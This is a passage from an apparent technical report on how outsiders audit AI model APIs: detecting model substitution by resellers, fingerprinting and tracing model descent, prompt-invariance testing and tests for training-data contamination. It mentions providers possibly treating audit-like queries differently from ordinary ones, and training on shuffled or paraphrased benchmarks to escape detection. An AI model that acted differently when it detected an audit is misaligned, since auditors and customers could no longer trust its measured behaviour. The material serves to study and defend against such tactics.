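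The 11 mismatches were probably not all cases of a reseller saving money. In four of them, the closest match was a more expensive model than the one named, such as GPT-4o for "GPT-4o-mini" or GPT-5 for "GPT-5-mini". A dishonest reseller would have no reason to do this, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models. The three honest endpoints in the researchers' own trial served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner, so they do not show how often the tool confuses GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. The matches with GLM and Qwen are more convincing, because those models come from different developers and are much cheaper to run.

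Ordinary benchmark scores may not reveal a swap. On the science questions in GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, so a customer who tried only those questions could easily have accepted the substitute. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite problem. LLMmap identified it correctly at all three resellers, and the MMD test found no difference on competition mathematics. Yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at each reseller and 84% through Google's API. The resellers may have been running the right model with its reasoning turned off or its answers cut short, but the researchers could not determine the cause. Even if the model was the right one, a published result for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" measured through these resellers would be badly wrong.

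### What a rejection means

A rejection shows that two endpoints behave differently on the tested prompts, but not why. Miao and colleagues measured how often their test rejected an endpoint that served the right model with different settings. The test rejected Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 31% of audits when they added a neutral system prompt or lowered the limit on answer length. It rejected DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits when a system prompt asked for direct answers, lowercase letters, even-handed choices or a particular output format. It rejected GPT-6 Sol in every audit under the largest changes, such as adding a persona or a long introductory text.

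Even a missing space can cause a rejection. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, while their rank-based test usually did not. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

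As tests become more sensitive, they will flag almost every provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared endpoints by asking them for random numbers and strings. Its test flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, which the paper attributes to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A customer therefore has to decide which differences matter before testing.

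Passing a test is also limited evidence that an endpoint serves the model it names, especially if the substitute could be a quantised version of that model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. With 10,000 training examples per version, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance, though similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

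Cai and colleagues also found that the MMD test had power below 0.2 against 8-bit versions of smaller models. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, although their median also covered 4-bit quantisation and watermarks, which alter the text more. The test had more power on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, it rejected no more often than it would for an honest endpoint. A provider might also treat queries that look like an audit differently from ordinary ones.

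Comparing outputs word for word does not reliably show whether an endpoint serves the model it names. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and always took the most likely token, which should make the same model give the same answer everywhere. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, probably because of rounding and differences in software.

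### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In July 2023, many users believed that ChatGPT had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, then compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. News reports presented this as proof of the decline.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without knowing any mathematics. They tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that the default answer had changed and that neither version had been good at the task. They made a similar objection to a finding that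 the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted, and the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so this result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the June version but not the March one. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to an instruction to think step by step. The original drop of 95 percentage points was mostly due to the choice of numbers, but the model also seems to have become less likely to work through the problem when asked.

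Both sides agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they disagreed about whether the change showed a loss of ability. A test for *P* = *Q* cannot settle that question. The change was also disclosed, since OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate names.

### A fault confirmed by Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic later confirmed that something was wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three faults in the company's servers. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic said it had not reduced the model's quality to cope with demand.

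The users were right that the answers had deteriorated, but Anthropic had not replaced or quantised the model. The company's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

An outside audit might have missed the routing fault too. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an audit of 250 requests would have included about two affected answers on average. But a given audit might have included none or many, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same group of servers. The tests rely on an auditor's requests being a fair sample of what everyone receives, but in this case two customers could have audited the same endpoint on the same day and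 reached opposite conclusions.

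## Identity and descent read from generated text

To check whether an endpoint serves the model it names, outsiders can compare it with that one model. But some applications do not say which model they run on, and others give a new name to what outsiders suspect is an existing model. In these cases, outsiders have to compare the endpoint with many reference models.

Suppose a company releases a model, X, whose answers look a lot like those of an older model, Y. X may be Y under another name, or a descendant made by training Y's weights further. X may also have its own weights and resemble Y only because it learned from similar data. This often happens through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). To distinguish between these histories, outsiders need evidence that fits one better than the others.

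### Diagnostic questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built the LLMmap tool to identify the model inside an application. This is harder than testing a bare model, because the application may add a system prompt, insert retrieved documents or ask for step-by-step reasoning, all of which change the answers. They therefore looked for questions whose answers vary a lot between models but little between applications that use the same model.

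Unusual questions worked best for telling models apart. A request for bomb-making instructions usually produces a refusal whose wording differs from model to model. A greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish shows which language the model replies in. Questions about training data often produce invented answers, which tend to be specific to each model.

Pasquini and colleagues used a search program to narrow about 50 candidate questions to eight that worked well together. They then trained a small neural network to identify a model from its answers, using 42 models, each in 75 simulated applications. When tested with system prompts and settings it had not seen, the network was right 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with only three.

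The network did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, which it identified about 85% of the time. It often confused this model with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, another company's fine-tuned version of it.

This version of LLMmap always returns one of its 42 names, even if the true model is not among them. A second version stores a numerical signature for each model and looks for the closest one, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training, and 81% for models left out of training and added to the database afterwards. When the database had no signature for a model, an extra classifier recognised this about 82% of the time. The closest match may therefore be wrong because the right model is missing from the database, so Zhang and colleagues, who used LLMmap to audit resellers, treat a match as support for a model's identity but not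 as proof.

### Asking a model for its name

Asking a model what it is can produce a wrong answer. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 open-weight models that misidentified themselves, including these six.

| Model | Developer | Name or maker given in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| falcon-40b-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
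| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral |

Most models in the study did not give their own name correctly when asked, and only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the wrong answers mainly to training on text generated by other models, usually OpenAI's. An operator can also put any name in the system prompt.

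If a new model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, its training data probably contained text generated by ChatGPT. The developer may have collected that text deliberately or picked it up with ordinary web pages. Neither would mean the model contains OpenAI's weights.

A wrong name can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered "Phi", so asking the models to identify themselves distinguishes them. "Who created you?" was the most reliable identity question, because system prompts affected the answers less.

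### Style in ordinary answers

Models can also be identified without special questions, because they differ in how they write ordinary answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified which model wrote a single answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

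To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
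| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone identifies the model most of the time. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Classifiers remained over 90% accurate after paraphrasing or translation had replaced most of the original words, so the models must also differ in what they include and how they organise it. However, each classifier was trained on text altered in the same way. One trained only on original answers might do much worse on paraphrases, so paraphrasing could still disguise the model.

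Closely related models can be harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But a classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, even though the second descends directly from the first. A large difference in style is therefore poor evidence that one model does not descend from another.

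Sun and colleagues also used style to look for a model's closest relative. They trained a classifier without one model's answers, then recorded which of the other models it attributed those answers to. It labelled 82.8% of Grok-2's answers as ChatGPT's. This shows that Grok-2 wrote more like ChatGPT than like the other four candidates, but the classifier could not answer "none of these", and the result is not evidence about the models' weights.

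### Completions as genes

Biologists infer how populations are related from how often they share variants of the same genes. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied this method to language models. A "gene" is a fragment of text for the model to continue, and the "alleles", or variants of the gene, are the possible continuations. If $P_1(a|g)$ is the probability that the first model continues fragment *g* with *a*, and $P_2(a|g)$ is the same for the second, the similarity of the two models is

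$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a|g)^2\right)}}$$

and the distance between them is $D=-\ln S$.

Suppose a fragment has two possible continuations. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.6 and 0.4.

$$S=\frac{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}{\sqrt{(0.8^2+0.2^2)(0.6^2+0.4^2)}}=\frac{0.56}{0.595}\approx0.94\qquad D\approx0.06$$

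Two models with identical probabilities would have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0, while two that never produced the same continuation would have a similarity of 0 and an infinite distance.

Yax and colleagues used 128 fragments of mathematical text or code and sampled 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 requests per model. They avoided fragments like "May the force be with", which every model would continue the same way. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because one model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den".

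A standard algorithm from biology then turns the distances into a family tree. Yax and colleagues tested this on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry the developers had published. The tree built from the mathematical fragments was entirely correct, while the one built from code had the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which came first. The algorithm also puts every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of the others.

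The full study covered 111 open and 45 closed models, and Yax and colleagues had to analyse most of the closed ones separately. A completion model continues exactly the text it receives. A chat API first adds markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, so the model replies to the text instead of continuing it. When the text ended with the code "if (monthnum3 == 6)", two Llama models continued with an opening brace, as a programmer would, while GPT-4 began a sentence with "It". Comparing these outputs would partly measure the difference between the interfaces. The completion group therefore included the open models and only 14 of the closed ones, all from OpenAI.

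Within both groups, models from the same family mostly clustered together. But OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B also appeared close to one another, although different developers had trained each from scratch. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, so models can appear related in the tree because they share training data, even if they have no common ancestor.

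### Shared wrong answers

Two models that give the same unusual wrong answers may be related, whereas shared right answers may only mean that both learned the facts. Li tested for this with the questions about obscure facts that were also used to estimate parameter counts. Of the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers, the test takes those that both models answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculates how often the wrong answers were the same.

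Among pairs of models from different developers with at least ten shared failures, the median match rate was 0% and the average 2%. Li treats a rate of 30% or more, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that two models are siblings with the same underlying weights. A rate between 10% and 30% suggests later post-training, continued pretraining or distillation from a shared ancestor, and a rate below 10% suggests full retraining.

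| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 89% | Later post-training |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | Not given here | 23% | Continued training on a shared base |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 10% | Shared base, different post-training |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 9% | Retrained |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 48 | 2% | Retrained |

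The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the few that outsiders can check against a developer's account. Anthropic described the model as a post-training update of Opus 4, so the test was correct that the two are related. But the match rate of 89% is far above the 10% to 30% range for later post-training, so the boundary between siblings and later post-training seems unreliable.

The counts are also so small that a single match can move a pair across the 10% boundary. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to 3 of 33 questions, and a fourth match would have put them in the "related" range. With 3 matches in 33, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 24%. GPT-5.4 and its Pro version matched on 7 of 69, and one match fewer would have made them look independently trained. Models that refuse often make the problem worse, because each refusal removes a question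 from the comparison. Li calls the individual verdicts suggestive rather than conclusive.

### How much unrelated models agree

The test depends on unrelated models rarely making the same mistake. This seems to hold for obscure facts with many possible answers, but not for multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

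Kinship between models explains only part of their agreement on errors. In the larger set, a shared base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their adjusted similarity is

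$$\kappa=\frac{0.75-0.653}{1-0.653}\approx0.28$$

A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, especially among instruction-tuned models. An investigator should therefore compare a suspicious pair with other pairs of equally capable models, not with random guessing.

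Faulty questions can also make models look related. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On one, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. The study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error.

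Models that write similarly also tend to make similar mistakes, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). Tieman and Markou measured how much structure two models' answers share by compressing them together. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately but 700 together, their compression distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If the answers were unrelated, they would compress to nearly 900 bytes together, and their distance would be close to 1. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this distance that depends only on length and character frequencies.

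Across 38 models, pairs whose writing differed more were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The effect was consistent but modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou say that similarity in writing could come from weights, post-training, prompts or sampling. If two models write alike and make the same mistakes, an investigator should not count these as two independent signs of shared weights.

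Some pairs of models agree far more than any of these trends would predict. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They differed on only about four of roughly 3,100 such questions. Two Llama models with a known relationship agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking text-unicorn and Palmyra. The two names may refer to nearly the same model, though a mistake in the leaderboard's records could also explain the agreement.

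### Descent or distillation

Sun and colleagues tested whether style reveals shared weights. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, although both started from the same weights.

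In these experiments, style depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the model's ancestry. An investigator who relied on style would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models were related and that the two copies of Qwen were not.

Mistakes about obscure facts are probably harder to pass on this way, because a few thousand ordinary conversations contain few such facts. Distillation on a larger scale might still pass them on. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared between 36% and 50% of its wrong answers with each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max. ERNIE can hardly be a direct descendant of all four, so Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of outputs from other models. If only two models had been compared, the same match rate could easily have been mistaken for evidence of shared weights.

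GPT-5 and Grok 4 are a more ambiguous case. They gave the same wrong answer to 8 of 21 questions. If unrelated models matched on each question with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least 8 matches would be about 1 in 250 million, so pure coincidence is unlikely even though Li compared some 14,000 pairs from different developers. But some questions have a tempting wrong answer, and a few of these would raise the match rate without any copying. For example, two unrelated models might both place an obscure hill with a Spanish name in Spain. Li does not consider the result strong enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

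Log-probabilities could help separate descent from distillation. Pasquini and colleagues describe a method by Yang and Wu that compares the vector spaces formed by two models' logits. Each space depends on the model's final matrix **W**, as the measurement of width does. A lightly fine-tuned descendant should keep nearly the same matrix as its parent, while a student trained from scratch would have its own, however closely it imitated the teacher's text. This comparison cannot be made through an API that returns only text.

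## How invariance tests work

The tests for identity and descent compare different models on the same prompts. An invariance test compares a model with itself. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the right answer, then counts how often the model's answer changes anyway. If *x* is the input, *T* is the change and *f* gives the model's answer, the model passes when

$$f(T(x))=f(x)$$

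Suppose a program labels tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative. In an invariance test, the tester changes a tweet in a way that should not affect its label, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a customer's request that an airline be the first to fly to Cuba. In a directional test, the output should change in a known direction, if it changes at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

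Neither test requires testers to know the right labels, so they can use any collection of tweets. But a program that labels every tweet neutral would pass both tests, so testers also need some tweets with known labels.

### CheckList and the commercial sentiment services

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues combined these three kinds of test in a method called CheckList (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). They ran it on closed sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two open-weight models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews. They generated many examples at once from templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". In the invariance tests, a model failed only if its label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts between two nearly tied labels did not count.

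| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a random link or username | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
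| "The company is Australian." | Known answer (neutral) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Known answer (positive or neutral) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The percentages are failure rates, and the quoted sentences are examples of many similar ones. The tests revealed faults that ordinary accuracy scores did not show. BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the film reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the time when the negation came at the end of a simple sentence.

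All three closed services failed that test at least 90% of the time. This is not a reliable sign that they ran something like BERT, because RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT and failed only 7.2% of the time. A much cruder program that just counted positive and negative words would fail too, because it would count "awful" as negative without accounting for "wasn't".

BERT and RoBERTa did badly on neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Google's service also failed on some neutral sentences, but outsiders could not tell whether this came from its training data, its cut-off for calling a text neutral, or something else. The test showed each system's errors, but explaining them required knowing how its developers had built it.

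All three services labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

CheckList was useful even to people with full access to a model. The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested the service extensively, but in a session of about five hours they used CheckList to find many faults they had not known about.

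### Checking that the right answer stays the same

If a change accidentally alters the right answer, a good model will fail the test. If 3% of a tester's paraphrases change the meaning of the question, a perfect model would appear to fail 3% of the time, and a model that missed the differences would score better.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. Another CheckList task was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, such as "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?" Replacing her name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, so this is an invariance test. If the tester replaces it in only one, the questions are no longer duplicates, and the same edit becomes a directional test.

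Test builders reduce the risk of accidental changes by limiting what they edit. CheckList used a language model to suggest replacement words, and could use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to keep only synonyms that fit the context. Users could also filter the suggestions by hand. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the question.

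None of this guarantees that the meaning stays the same, so a tester should also read the pairs on which the model's answer changed. This is usually manageable. If a model changes 6% of its answers to 1,000 prompts, there are 60 pairs to read.

Some small changes in wording change the task. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes from scientific data, using prompts that differed mainly in emphasis. For one pair of prompts, Gemini's two lists had an overlap of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the shorter list lies entirely within the longer one. ChatGPT scored 0.85 and Claude 1.00. The models usually gave similar lists when given the same prompt again, so randomness does not explain the low score. But some prompts stressed the size of a gene's effect and others its statistical significance. The gene with the largest effect is not always the most significant one, so a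 model may be right to change its list.

### Extracting the answer from generated text

Unlike a sentiment service, which returns a label, a generative model returns text, so the tester has to work out which answer the text contains. If the right answer is option B and the model writes "The second option is correct," a program that searches for the letter B would mark it wrong. If a new prompt makes the model write "B" instead, the program would report a change, although the answer is the same. A similar problem arose in the 2023 dispute over ChatGPT, when formatting marks around GPT-4's code stopped the code from running.

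Hua and colleagues measured how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with their 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first scored the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B by which answer option it gave the highest probability. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. They then had another language model read Gemma's written answers and judge whether they were correct. The standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates, so it was probably 1.7.)

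The scoring method also affected which model looked best. When Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template, the average correlation between rankings was 0.30 with the original scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

A judge is not always necessary. The ordinary scoring program for the mathematics benchmark MATH already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Rigid scoring therefore caused much of the apparent sensitivity.

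Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if rewording a test makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure ranged from 52% on the difficult science questions in GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

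They took this as further evidence that templates have little effect, but it also means that about a quarter of the questions got both right and wrong answers. The share whose answers changed at all could be higher, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately reports how often paraphrasing turns right answers wrong and wrong answers right.

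Using a model as the judge adds some noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 7.9% when they judged the same material repeatedly at temperature 0. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small changes to the judge's instructions, such as the order of the marking criteria, also shifted its scores. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from two judges, so this was probably not a serious problem in their study. Judge noise matters more in a test that looks for changes of only a few per cent.

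### Correcting for repetition

A model may change its answer even when the tester sends the same prompt again, because of random sampling or rounding on the server. How often this happens varies widely between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict people's survey answers ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On one question, agreement between the runs was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

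To correct for this, a tester can send each original prompt twice and its paraphrase once. Comparing the two answers to the original gives the repetition rate, and comparing the first of these answers with the answer to the paraphrase gives the paraphrase rate. Suppose two models get these results.

| Model | Answers changed on repetition | Answers changed on paraphrase | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
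| A | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| B | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

B's answers change less often, so it is steadier for a customer who just wants consistent answers. But 6% of A's answers would have changed without any paraphrasing, so the new wording accounts for only about 4 percentage points of A's changes, compared with about 5 for B. B is therefore slightly more sensitive to wording.

Subtraction is only approximate, because a random change can cancel one caused by the wording. For yes-or-no questions, if the two kinds of change are independent, the share of answers that the wording alone would change is

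$$e=\frac{d-r}{1-2r}$$

where *d* is the paraphrase rate and *r* the repetition rate. This gives 4.5% for A and 5.1% for B, so B is still more sensitive, but by less.

Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts per model, the one-point gap between the excesses has a standard error of about 1.5 points if we treat the four rates as independent. The tester would need about 8,000 prompts for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level.

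Longer answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares them by similarity in meaning instead of by matching tokens. It samples several answers to each version of a prompt and compares the two groups much as the MMD test compares two endpoints. The test cannot detect a change in meaning that the similarity measure misses.

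### Separating one cause from general sensitivity

To find out whether a particular detail affects the answer, a tester needs to compare changing that detail with making an edit that leaves it alone, as well as correcting for repetition. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference is only about seven questions, so the model may simply be sensitive to any edit rather than biased by gender.

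One recommendation is to compare a targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters about the same share of the tokens. Matching the share matters because larger edits would be expected to change more answers. The type of harmless edit may matter less. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different types of harmless edit had largely equivalent effects, as if each just added noise.

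Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. After they added the paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Counting changed answers can miss such effects. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues found that tests using the probabilities themselves were much more powerful. A tester who has to estimate these probabilities by repeating prompts would need about 140 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%.

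### The order test for training data

Invariance tests can also show whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Many benchmarks are lists of separate questions whose order makes no difference, a property known as exchangeability. A model that was not trained on the list should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If a model gives the published order a higher probability than nearly all shuffled versions, it was probably trained on the list and memorised part of the sequence.

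Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester joins all the questions into one text and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then does the same for *m* shuffled versions. If *b* of these score higher than the published order, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the published order scores higher than all 999 shuffles, *p* = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If 49 of the shuffles score higher than the published order, *p* = 50/1,000 = 0.05. With *m* shuffles, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(*m* + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing the dataset into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they subtract the average score of the shuffled versions from the score of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether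 these differences are above zero on average.

To check the method, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable when the training data contained about four copies of a test set. A high p-value therefore does not show that a model never saw the dataset. The test also detects only copies in the published order, so a developer who shuffled or paraphrased the questions before training could escape detection.

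A low p-value can be misleading if the published order is not arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models with 7 billion parameters and reported that they had trained on datasets including XQuAD, a multilingual reading test. But XQuAD groups questions about the same passage, which could make its published order more predictable even to a model that had never seen it. Oren and colleagues guarded against this problem by also testing BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature. If BioMedLM also assigned a higher probability to the published order, something other than exposure to the dataset had to be the cause.

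The order test needs the log-probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. The leading closed APIs do not return these, and OpenAI still offers log-probabilities for some models only on text that the model generates. A tester could try to rebuild the score by requesting the next token after every position in the dataset, but even 20 alternatives per request would not always include the right token. Testing a dataset of 50,000 tokens in 1,000 orders this way would take 50 million requests. In practice, outsiders can use the test on open-weight models but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

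Most other tests for training data compare texts that a model probably saw with texts it could not have seen, and the two groups usually differ in date and topic. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) outperformed the best published results on eight such test sets without querying any model, using only features such as dates and typical words. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, September 2026) reported an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, using repeated sampling to estimate how likely the model was to produce each word of a text. But its test set, which Yi and Li (2026) built for *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, compares Wikipedia text about events added in 2015 and 2016 with text about events added in 2025. GPT-5-Chat may predict the older texts better because it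 learned about the events elsewhere, even if it never saw those texts.

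## Invariance results for closed and open generalists

Researchers often study an open-weight model and hope that the findings carry over to closed ones. They can test this by giving both kinds of model the same questions, changing the questions in the same way, and comparing how the answers change. Most such experiments use school arithmetic, logic or simple text puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

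### Rewritten arithmetic problems

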